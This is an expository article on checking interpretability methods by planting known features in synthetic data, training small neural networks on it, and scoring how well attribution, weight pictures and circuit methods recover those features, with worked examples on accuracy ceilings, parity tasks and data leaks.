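# Testing Interpretability Methods on Small Neural Networks with Synthetic Data Whose Features Are Known

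## Why interpretability methods need a test with a known answer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, and training automatically changes those numbers until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Nobody writes the final numbers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what they compute. Researchers have built many methods for finding out, but the output of such a method, a picture or a list of scores, is hard to check. One way to check it is to try the method on a small problem whose answer is already known. The researcher plants a pattern in artificial data, makes it the only thing that predicts the label, trains a small network on the data, and sees whether the method reports the pattern.

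### The network and the explanations

The network in these tests is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network. With one hidden layer and one output it fits on a line:

$$y = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) + c$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a constant from $b$, and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the hidden activations. The output $y$ is a weighted sum of these activations, with weights $v$, plus a constant $c$. Deeper MLPs repeat the hidden step.

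Without the ReLU, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights would be the explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes how researchers use a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer when they grade explanations of it. With the ReLU, an input's effect depends on which neurons the other inputs have activated, so researchers can't read the correct explanation directly from the weights as they can for a linear model.

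An explanation is usually meant to find a "feature", a word with no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper is written with the third in mind and acknowledges that it is slightly circular. Work on attribution often uses "feature" for a single input, such as one pixel or one column of a table. A planted feature is easier to define, because it is a pattern that the dataset's designer put into the inputs and made predictive of the label.

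Explanations come in several forms. A weight picture lays out a neuron's incoming weights so that a person can read them. MNIST is a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and the example code in scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* reshapes a neuron's 784 weights into an image of the same size. An attribution map scores how much each input contributed to a single prediction. A circuit explanation is a claim that a particular small set of neurons and connections carries out some task.

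A decomposition of hidden activations rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a long list, ideally with one direction per feature. Researchers usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to do this. Decomposition is needed because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that superposition causes interference, in which a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input.

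### A digit classifier without an answer key

In 2020 Stanislav Böhm and colleagues studied an MLP small enough that one might hope to read all of it. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 26,432 weights, and it classified more than 95% of MNIST test images correctly. They pruned it by removing weights, resetting the remaining ones to their starting values and retraining. With 539 weights left, about 2% of the original number, the network still classified 90.5% of the images correctly. They then drew the remaining computation as a graph and the first-layer weights as pictures.

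Some of the pictures looked to Böhm and colleagues like detectors of recognisable shapes, and others more like detectors of random pixels. When they left the first layer unpruned, accuracy rose to 93.5% and the later layers became much easier to follow, but it was less clear what each first-layer picture detected.

A reader who commented on the work attributed several of the pictures mostly to how the MNIST images were prepared, rather than to the shapes of digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes scaling each digit to fit a 20×20 box and then shifting it so that its centre of mass sits in the middle of the 28×28 field. A tall digit centred by its box would have four blank rows above it and four below. But a 7 has most of its ink near the top. If its centre of mass lies, say, two rows above the middle of its box, the shift moves it two rows down and leaves only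 two blank rows below it. A 1 is neither top-heavy nor bottom-heavy, so it stays where it is. Ink near the bottom edge is therefore evidence against a 1, and the commenter read two of the pictures as detectors of that ink. The commenter similarly argued that the tail of a 2 reaches further right than any part of a 3 can, because a 3 has most of its ink on the right and centring shifts it left.

This explanation is good because it accounts for odd details and predicts that a network trained on digits centred by their bounding boxes would need a quite different strategy. It also fits a remark by LeCun and colleagues that some other kinds of classifier make fewer errors with that kind of centring. But the pictures with no visible structure could be explained in several ways. According to the scikit-learn documentation, unstructured weights may be ones the network never used, and longer training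 gives smoother pictures. Heavy pruning would also leave scattered dots, as would a neuron that really does respond to scattered pixels.

Nobody had a known correct answer to check the commenter's reading against. Someone could test it by shifting the digits and watching the outputs, but this would settle only one claim about one network. It would not show how often people misread weight pictures, which a person needs to know before relying on another such reading.

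### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that evaluations of explanations often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The commenter's account of the 7 and the 1 is highly plausible and may well be faithful, but being plausible does not make it faithful.

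An explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge reads one for a prediction that a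 defendant will reoffend.

Some interpretability methods can produce a readable explanation of a network whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no learned feature for the explanation to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce such explanations. The paper is named after a brain-imaging study in which the standard analyses of the time found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

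Circuits have the same weakness, as a more recent experiment in the spirit of the MNIST study shows. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* took small language models in which most weights are zero and pruned them further to extract the circuit for a given task. The circuits were small and looked interpretable. The paper then tried a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit for that as well, with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but pruning had evidently assembled a mechanism that served no purpose in the original model.

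Researchers have no agreed way to check whether an explanation of an ordinary network is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the decision process is not directly observable and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that if researchers could extract the true importance of each input from a black-box model, it would not be a black box and they would not need the explanation. Synthetic data with planted features avoids this problem because researchers choose the features before they train the network. The planted features are the right answer to test against only if the network learns to use them.

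### Data ground truth and model ground truth

By planting a pattern, the designer settles the data ground truth: the inputs or patterns that determine the label according to the rule that generated the data. An interpretability method should report the model ground truth, the inputs or patterns that the trained network's output depends on, whether or not they match the rule. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same line, and they compute the second kind by intervention. They remove or alter one component $S_j$ of the input $x$ and take the change in the network's output as that component's true importance:

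$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

This quantity exists even for a network that performs badly, since a wrong prediction also depends on something.

The data ground truth and the model ground truth can differ even in a tiny example. Each image has three pixels, A, B and C, which are either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when A is on. Through an oversight, B always has the same value as A, while C is random. Training could produce a network with a single hidden neuron that computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 \cdot A + 1 \cdot B + 0 \cdot C)$, which classifies every image correctly. In an image where A and B are both on, switching off B lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, while switching off only A leaves it unchanged. The model ground truth is therefore B, although the data ground truth is A. If methods are graded against the labelling rule, one that correctly attributes the network's output entirely to B scores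 zero, and one that wrongly attributes it to A gets full marks.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) got this result with an actual trained network. Their dataset had two classes with one image each, and each image contained two planted features, an object in the centre and another at the edge. The trained network reached 100% accuracy. They then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network was still 100% accurate on the edge objects but only 50% accurate, which is chance, on the central ones. The experiment shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using half of the planted features, but with only two training images, it can't show how often this happens.

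The right ground truth depends on the purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two variants of SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each changes the expected output as it becomes known. One variant breaks the correlations between inputs and the other keeps them. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from health-survey data on 25,535 people, leaving body mass index out of the model. The variant that breaks correlations gave body mass index no credit, while the other gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model used.

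The first variant did better for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what would change this particular model's decision. The second did better for a biologist, who cares about the genes and not about the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the second variant recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model. Both uses are legitimate, but a researcher who tests an interpretability method wants to know whether it describes the network, so the model ground truth is the relevant one.

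### Plant, train, explain, score

The test avoids this difficulty by trying to make the two ground truths match. It has four steps, and the result is meaningful only if each step supports a particular inference.

The designer plants a feature and must make sure that nothing else in the data predicts the label. A network that beats chance on fresh examples must then have learned at least part of the planted feature. If something else, such as pixel B, also predicts the label, the network could beat chance without learning the planted feature.

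After training, accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the feature as planted. A network that tells squares from circles might use the whole square, its straight lines or its corners, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and equally accurate networks can differ on this. A network may also ignore one class's pattern altogether. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a graph classifier that outputs the first class by default and switches to the second only when it detects the second's pattern, so it would be wrong to explain its output by detection of the first class's pattern. Similarly, in the MNIST study's version with the unpruned first layer, the output for the digit 2 was a constant, and an image counted as a 2 whenever the other outputs were low enough. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence of what the network uses, for instance from removing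 the planted pattern and checking whether the output changes, or from setting the weights by hand.

An interpretability method's results have to come from the trained network it is run on. A person who knows which features were planted may see them in a blotchy weight picture even if they aren't there. The method itself can also fail, and Zhang and colleagues recall earlier work showing that some attribution methods return the same map after an experimenter replaces the network's weights with random ones, so the map cannot reflect anything the network learned. Running the method on an untrained copy of the network is an easy control.

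The last step computes a recovery score, which measures how closely the method's output matches the planted feature. A low score can mean that the method missed what the network does, or that the network never learned what the designer planted. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. His example is an MLP trained on clusters of points. The planted scores give the horizontal input no importance for one cluster, but the MLP's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster using that input, so a method that faithfully described the MLP would get a lower score.

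The choice of score also matters. In another of his examples, the true importances of three inputs are 0.32, 0.2 and 0.42, and an explanation assigns them 0.21, 0.3 and 0.12. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which compares their directions, is fairly high at 0.81, even though the explanation ranks the inputs in reverse order.

Even if the first three steps are sound, failing a test is more conclusive than passing one. Zhang and colleagues explain that if an attribution method scores below the required level on one network, this refutes the claim that it is faithful for every network of that class, but a good score on one network leaves the others untested.

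## Building a dataset whose only learnable pattern is known

Most published tests plant their features in one of three ways. The designer adds a shape to images of random noise, computes the label from a few columns of a random table, or applies a logical rule to random bits. Noise is a convenient background because the designer can guarantee that it is unrelated to the label. Photographs also work if the designer reassigns their labels so that the original scenes no longer predict them. In tests of decomposition methods, the designer often skips the inputs and generates sparse hidden activations directly.

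### Three recipes

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 8×8-pixel images from the equation

$$x = \lambda_1 a y + \lambda_2 d \rho + \lambda_3 \eta$$

Here $y$ is the label, either −1 or 1, and $a$ is the planted pattern, two blobs of opposite sign on the left side of the image. The term $\eta$ is random noise in every pixel. The middle term is a distractor, a pattern $d$ with blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, whose strength $\rho$ varies at random from image to image. The three $\lambda$s weight the terms and sum to 1. No pixel in the right half of the image predicts the label by itself, so a method that highlights the upper right corner is visibly highlighting something other than the planted pattern. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used a similar scheme with tetrominoes,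 the four-square pieces in Tetris, as the planted shapes.

For tables, the designer fills every input column with random numbers and computes the label from a few of those columns. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) built six such tables in *WISCA*, drawing every input value uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is a number in datasets 3 and 4 and a class in the other four.

| Dataset | Columns | Columns in the rule | Rule |
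|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | class 0 if F2·F3/F9 < F17, otherwise class 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | class 0 if F55³ + F5² − F25 < 0, otherwise class 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 4 | sin(F60) + cos(F58) + tanh(F56) + F1 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | X = 2·F7 + F3/3 + F4 − F10, cut into three classes at −4 and 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 4 | X = 13·F27 − F22 + F16² − 1.5·F12, cut into six classes at −12, −6, 0, 6 and 14 |

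A network could classify well without using every column in the rule, so a list of those columns is not enough to score an interpretability method. In dataset 6, F27 has a coefficient of 13 and accounts for about 97.5% of the variance of X. A classifier that used only F27 would be right roughly 93% of the time. If a network ignored the other three columns, a method that correctly reported this would score lower when graded against the full list.

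Logical rules on random bits avoid that problem if the designer chooses the rule well. Under a majority rule on three bits, each bit predicts the label 75% of the time, so a network can again get by with part of the rule. Parity is the opposite extreme. Write each bit as −1 or 1, pick $k$ of the $n$ bits, and let the label be their product:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

If a classifier ignores one of the $k$ bits, flipping that bit changes the label but not the classifier's output. The classifier is therefore right on exactly one input in each pair of inputs that differ only in that bit. The two inputs are equally likely, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, however it uses the other bits. A network that beats chance on fresh parity data must therefore depend on all $k$ planted bits.

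The same property makes parity hard to learn. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a learner who has guessed all but one of the bits correctly gets no sign of being close, because only the full set correlates with the label. They trained small networks on it, including two-layer MLPs with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons. For $n$ of 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ of 2, 3 or 4, every combination of settings still reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs, given a suitable learning rate. Most training curves showed no visible progress for a long stretch and then a rapid fall in error, so a designer who stops training early may wrongly conclude that the network can't learn the rule.

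According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026), a network needs only on the order of $k$ hidden neurons to store a parity of $k$ known bits, however many irrelevant bits there are. To find those $k$ bits from gradients of a given precision, it needs a starting set of neurons whose diversity grows at least as fast as $n^{k-2}$. Designers can compensate by using fewer irrelevant bits when $k$ is larger. The experiments in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) used 2 of 400 bits, 3 of 100 and 4 of 50, which give about 80,000, 160,000 and 230,000 candidate subsets.

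These recipes can also be combined. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) uses a model in which the label depends on a few hidden bits, and the network receives each bit only through a cluster of noisy inputs. With one hidden bit and Gaussian noise, the task is to detect a pattern in image noise. The task becomes a parity when the label is the product of two hidden bits, since neither cluster alone predicts the label.

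### An 8×8 example in full

An example dataset consists of 8×8 images in which every pixel starts as independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images in class 1, and only those, have 1 added to each pixel of a 2×2 block in a fixed place. The classes are equally common.

The best possible classifier follows from comparing how likely an image is under each class. For a block pixel with value $x_i$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

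$$\frac{x_i^2}{2} - \frac{(x_i - 1)^2}{2} = x_i - \frac{1}{2}$$

The other 60 pixels have the same distribution in both classes, so they don't help distinguish them. The best rule is to answer "class 1" when the sum $s$ of the four block pixels is above 2. This sum has mean 0 in class 0 and mean 4 in class 1, with standard deviation 2 in both. The threshold is therefore one standard deviation from either mean, and the rule is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An MLP can implement this rule with a single hidden neuron that has equal weights on the four pixels.

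This 84.1% is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy that any classifier could reach using a stated set of features. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class means of those features and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \Phi\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give a version that also covers correlated noise, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) states the same result as an error rate. Leaving out block pixels shortens $\delta$ and lowers the ceiling:

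| Block pixels used | Length of δ | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 69.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The network's accuracy now sets a minimum number of planted pixels that it must be using. If its true accuracy is above 80.7%, it must use all four, because no classifier restricted to three can exceed that accuracy. If its true accuracy is above 76.0%, it must use at least three, and if above 69.1%, at least two.

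The true accuracy has to be estimated from a test set, and small sets are too noisy for this. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a measured 83% is almost six standard errors above the three-pixel ceiling. With 200 images, the size of the validation sets that Wilming and colleagues used, the standard error is over 2.5 points, so the same 83% would not show that the true accuracy is above the ceiling.

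Accuracy above the three-pixel ceiling shows that a network uses all four block pixels, but accuracy below it doesn't show that the network ignores one. A neuron with weight 1 on each block pixel and 0.2 or −0.2 at random on each of the other 60 would use all four, yet its accuracy would be about 78.5% because the extra weights add noise. A network can also exceed the ceiling without using the four pixels equally. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.4 on the block give 83.0%, which is above the ceiling even though one pixel has much less influence than the others.

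The ceiling also exposes leaks, which are routes to the label that the designer did not intend. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 86% would be about five standard errors above the 84.1% ceiling. Luck is an implausible explanation for a gap that large, so the data or the split into training and test sets must contain a leak. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes the same comparison for ordinary datasets, where researchers have to estimate the ceiling because they can't calculate it before training, as they can with planted data.

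### Design choices

Signal strength determines how much accuracy can show about what the network has learned. If the designer raised the block by 4 instead of 1, the network could reach 97.7% accuracy from a single pixel and 99.8% from two. Learning the rest of the block would then barely improve accuracy, so accuracy could hardly show whether the network had learned it. If the signal is too weak, the network may learn nothing. Clark and colleagues tried 20 strengths per task and chose ones at which average test accuracy reached at least 80%. The drawback is that harder tasks can need much stronger signals. In their 8×8 version, the signal's weight in the mixture was 0.18 for shapes in fixed places and 0.65 for shapes that moved and rotated. Moving shapes also needed a strong signal in the full-size version, and Clark and colleagues advise caution about those results because such conspicuous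 shapes are unlike most real objects.

A block in a fixed position is easier to analyse because each pixel has the same meaning in every image, so a person can compare the weights directly with the planted block. If the block can appear anywhere in an 8×8 image, it has 49 possible places, and an MLP has to learn each one separately because its structure doesn't relate them to each other. The simple ceiling formula no longer applies. The best classifier computes $e^{s_p - 2}$ for each place $p$, where $s_p$ is the sum of the four pixels there, and predicts class 1 if the average over the 49 places is above 1. The designer can estimate the ceiling by running this rule on simulated images. Moving the block also creates a second usable pattern, since class 1 images are brighter overall. Total brightness alone gives 59.9% accuracy. Planting a different shape with the same number of pixels in class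 0 removes that cue.

Correlated noise is more realistic, but it can make pixels outside the planted feature useful. Suppose a network receives one block pixel and one neighbour outside the block, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The neighbour alone doesn't predict the label, but the network can use it to estimate the block pixel's noise and subtract it. This raises the best possible accuracy from 69.1% to 79.8%. The neighbour is a suppressor variable, an input that helps prediction only by cancelling noise in another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-input model of this kind, in which the best classifier generally has to use the suppressor.

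The effect can be large. When Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise in the 8×8 version with fixed shapes, they also cut the signal's weight from 0.18 to 0.0125, yet the MLP's accuracy rose from 87.9% to 99.9%. Correlated noise is useful for testing how methods treat suppressors, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also uses it for this purpose. But correlated noise is a poor choice for a first test because a good network should no longer use only the planted pixels, so the pixel-counting argument fails.

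If the designer plants several features, the network may learn one and ignore the rest, as Zhang and colleagues' network did with the central objects. Even a single shape per class can give the network more than one pattern to learn. If class 0 always has a shape in the top left and class 1 always has one in the bottom right, the network can recognize class 1 by the shape in the bottom right or by the empty top left. Clark and colleagues therefore counted both locations as important in every image.

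The ceiling assumes perfect knowledge of the two classes, and Theisen and colleagues caution that a model trained on a limited sample may be very unlikely to reach it. By a rough calculation for the 8×8 example, a simple classifier whose weights are the difference between the two classes' average images would reach about 78% accuracy after 100 training images, 83% after 800 and 84% after 8,000. An MLP has more weights to fit and may need more images. The ceiling is harder to reach with larger images if the block stays the same size. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that the number of examples needed hardly grows with the number of inputs, but only when the total signal grows in proportion to that number.

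A single training run is weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the time a network took to learn parity depended mainly on its random starting weights and much less on which examples it then saw. If only one start in five succeeds, a researcher who tries one will usually see a failure. The data should vary too, as in Wilming and colleagues' study, which generated 100 datasets for each signal strength. Banegas-Luna and colleagues trained each model ten times per dataset but evaluated explanations only for the most accurate run, so their results don't show how much explanations vary between runs.

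### Leaks and how to find them

In describing *xaitimesynth*, a software package that plants patterns in time series, Baer (2026) warns that generating the data can introduce unintended differences between the classes that a model may exploit. For instance, if the noise in the 8×8 images had a standard deviation of 1.1 in class 1 and 1.0 in class 0, a network could reach about 70% accuracy from that difference alone. Comparing the variance of the pixels outside the planted pattern in each class would reveal this difference.

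Normalisation can cause a leak that the accuracy ceiling does not reveal. Many image pipelines subtract each image's own mean. If the designer does this after planting the block, the pixels of every image sum to zero, so the sum of the 60 outer pixels is minus the sum of the block. A network could then reach 83.4% accuracy from the outer pixels alone. That is also the ceiling for the whole normalised image, and it is only slightly below the original 84.1%, so the accuracy would look normal. Z-scoring, which Baer's package offers as an option, has the same effect if the designer applies it to each example separately.

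Using the same constants for every image fixes this. Clark and colleagues divide all images by the largest absolute value in the dataset. They also centre their photographic backgrounds before adding the shape, which is safe too. Theisen and colleagues prove that an invertible transformation leaves the accuracy ceiling for the whole image unchanged, but one that mixes pixels can still move information out of the block. A separate classifier trained on only the 60 outer pixels checks for this directly, and it should score 50%.

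Another useful control is to repeat the experiment with the signal set to zero. Wilming and colleagues did this and got 50% accuracy on validation images and 60% on training images, so the classifier had memorised a little noise but had found no leak. This control would not detect the normalisation problem, which occurs only when the block is present.

If shapes vary in position but always stay entirely inside the image, different shapes cover pixels near the edges at different rates. A 2×2 block covers a given pixel in the middle of the top row in 2 of its 49 possible positions, or 4%. A horizontal bar of four pixels covers the same pixel in 4 of its 40 positions, or 10%. A network could use this difference instead of the shapes to tell the classes apart, much as the MNIST network apparently used ink near the bottom edge. The designer can check for the difference by subtracting the average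 image of one class from that of the other. With 10,000 images per class and shapes of brightness 1, the result at that pixel would be about 0.06, four times its standard error. If shapes that run off one edge continue at the opposite one, every pixel is equally likely to be covered.

If a fifth of the test images also appear in the training set and the network has memorised them, its accuracy could rise from 84.1% to as much as 87.3%. This overlap usually comes from generating both sets with the same random seed, and Baer's example code uses a different seed for each. Measuring the distance from every test image to its nearest training image reveals any copies, because their distance is zero, while two independent 8×8 noise images are typically about 11 units apart. Duplicates are harder to avoid with short bit strings. There are only 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so a training set of several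 thousand will contain nearly all of them, and the network can pass the test by memorising the answer for each string. With 30 bits there are about a billion strings, and accidental repeats are rare.

When most examples belong to one class, a network can score well without learning the intended pattern. In an 8×8 dataset with 90% of its images in class 0, a network that always answered "class 0" would score 90% without using any pixels. Imbalance can arise easily, as the tables of Banegas-Luna and colleagues show. Dataset 1 is exactly balanced because its rule amounts to comparing two products with the same distribution. But in dataset 5, X can't fall below −1, so the class for values under −4 never occurs, and about 95% of the rows belong to a single class. In dataset 6, X lies between −2.5 and 14, which leaves three of the six classes empty. Counting the labels in each dataset before training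 would reveal both problems. Fixing the number of examples per class prevents them. *Gaining Understanding of Neural Networks with Programmatically Generated Data* (O'Sullivan, Kennedy and Mohammadi-Aragh, 2026) does this with 185 images of each digit.

### Features that people can read

Wilming and colleagues remark that a pattern should have a simple structure, for instance sparse and compact, so that a person can understand it. The 2×2 block qualifies because its pixels are few, adjacent and equally bright. The MLP has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so if the designer shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the ceilings would stay the same and the network would learn equally well on average. But a person looking at its weights would see four scattered dots.

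Choosing readable features therefore restricts the test to a tiny part of what a network might learn. Of the 635,376 ways to choose four pixels from 64, only 49 are 2×2 blocks. A method may also do well on blocks because it blurs its output or favours connected regions, which would not help with scattered pixels. Running the method on both the original and the shuffled images, and undoing the shuffle before scoring, would reveal this bias.

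A feature can also be easy to state but hard to picture. For example, "an odd number of these three bits are on" fully describes a parity rule. But no single bit means anything by itself under this rule, so marking the three bits on a picture shows which bits the rule uses without showing the rule itself.

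## Showing that the trained network uses the planted feature

A planted feature can predict the label perfectly and still have no influence on the trained network, as with pixel A in the three-pixel example. Researchers can rule this out by changing the labels so that only the planted feature predicts them, by removing the feature from an input and measuring how the output changes, or by skipping training and setting the weights by hand.

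### Why a network may ignore a perfect cue

Training changes the weights only while the network's predictions are wrong or uncertain. In a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, the gradient for the weight on an input $x_A$ is $(p - y)\,x_A$, where $y$ is the label (0 or 1) and $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Once some other input has brought $p$ close to $y$, this gradient is almost zero, so the weight on $x_A$ hardly changes, however well $x_A$ predicts the label.

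Suppose input A is 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, while input B is 3 and −3. Either input alone is enough for perfect accuracy. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes B's weight three times as much as A's. B's values are also three times as large, so B contributes nine times as much to the output. A designer who planted A and overlooked B would get a perfect classifier, 90% of whose output comes from B. A network with hidden layers can ignore a cue altogether, as Zhang and colleagues' network ignored the central objects.

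Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in a published benchmark, as they report in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Adebayo and colleagues (2020) had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly matched the class. Their network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct attribution map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Accuracy on the background alone shows that the background is sufficient, but not that the network ignores the animal, so the benchmark had no basis for treating attribution to the animal as an error. Cutting out the animal also leaves a hole in its shape, and a network could recognise a dog from that outline.

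Redundant cues can make a faithful method look bad. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods placed 94% to 96% of their attribution on the shape. When some shapes appeared more often on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to between 50% and 53%. Lee and colleagues think it fell because the network relied on the background. If they are right, the methods placed less attribution on the shape because they correctly reflected what the network used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that an unfaithful attribution map can also look good, since it can match the planted region perfectly even when the network relies on something outside that region.

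Some recent tests still assume that the network uses what the designer planted. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses the shape as the ground truth. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so it is safe to count attribution to them as an error. But the paper "reasonably" assumes, but does not show, that the network's decision regions match the whole shape, and part of the shape might be enough to identify the class.

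### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to weaken every other cue until the network can't reach high accuracy without the planted one. Suppose the dataset consists of photographs of two bird species and the planted feature is a watermark. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each photograph, keep the original label with probability $r$ and otherwise switch it to the other label.
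2. Add the watermark according to the new label, for instance to every photograph now in class 1 and to no others.
3. Train a network on the modified photographs and measure its accuracy on modified photographs that it has not seen.
4. If the accuracy is above $\max(r, 1-r)$, conclude that the network uses the watermark.

The conclusion follows because a network that doesn't use the watermark can predict the new label only from the bird. Even if it identifies every species correctly, it will be right with probability $r$ if it answers with the species' original label and $1-r$ if it answers with the other one, and no rule does better than the better of these two. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 70% when $r = 0.7$, or 50% when $r = 0.5$, where the bird doesn't help predict the label. With more than two classes, the limit is the highest probability that any original class receives any particular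 new label.

The test photographs must also be numerous enough to rule out luck. If $p^*$ is the limit and there are $N$ test images, a network that doesn't use the watermark gets at least $k$ of them right with a probability of at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues tested each network on 200 photographs. With $r = 0.5$, a network that does not use the watermark has at most a 0.28% chance of getting 120 or more right, and a chance of about $10^{-44}$ of getting 190 or more right. With $r = 0.9$, the chance of getting 190 or more right is at most 0.8%. At $r = 0.5$, an accuracy of 95% is therefore overwhelming evidence that the network uses the watermark, but if a researcher trained 100 networks at $r = 0.9$, about one could reach that accuracy by luck.

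The answer key also has to include places where the absence of a mark is informative, like the empty corners in Clark and colleagues' images. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place that any version of the manipulation could have changed, and use the same region for every image. If a watermark can land anywhere in a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts. This makes the key less precise. For example, one class might have a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom. If the network uses only the bottom, a map that highlights only the top still gets a perfect score.

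For their main experiment Zhou and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers, on pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$. They altered the photographs in one class by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, dimming the centre, or shifting the colours or adding noise in a stripe. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the study scored attribution maps only for those. The score was the share of total attribution inside the region $F$ that the manipulation could change:

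$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$. Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution inside a region that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better with more visible watermarks, where it is less useful because people can find them without help.

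Part of the missing 31% may be correct attribution. Photographs vary in brightness, so a network detecting a dimmed centre can do better by comparing the centre with its surroundings. The surroundings are then suppressor variables, and a faithful method would assign them some importance. The accuracy shows that the network depends on the manipulated region, but not that it depends only on that region. This matters less for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the photograph.

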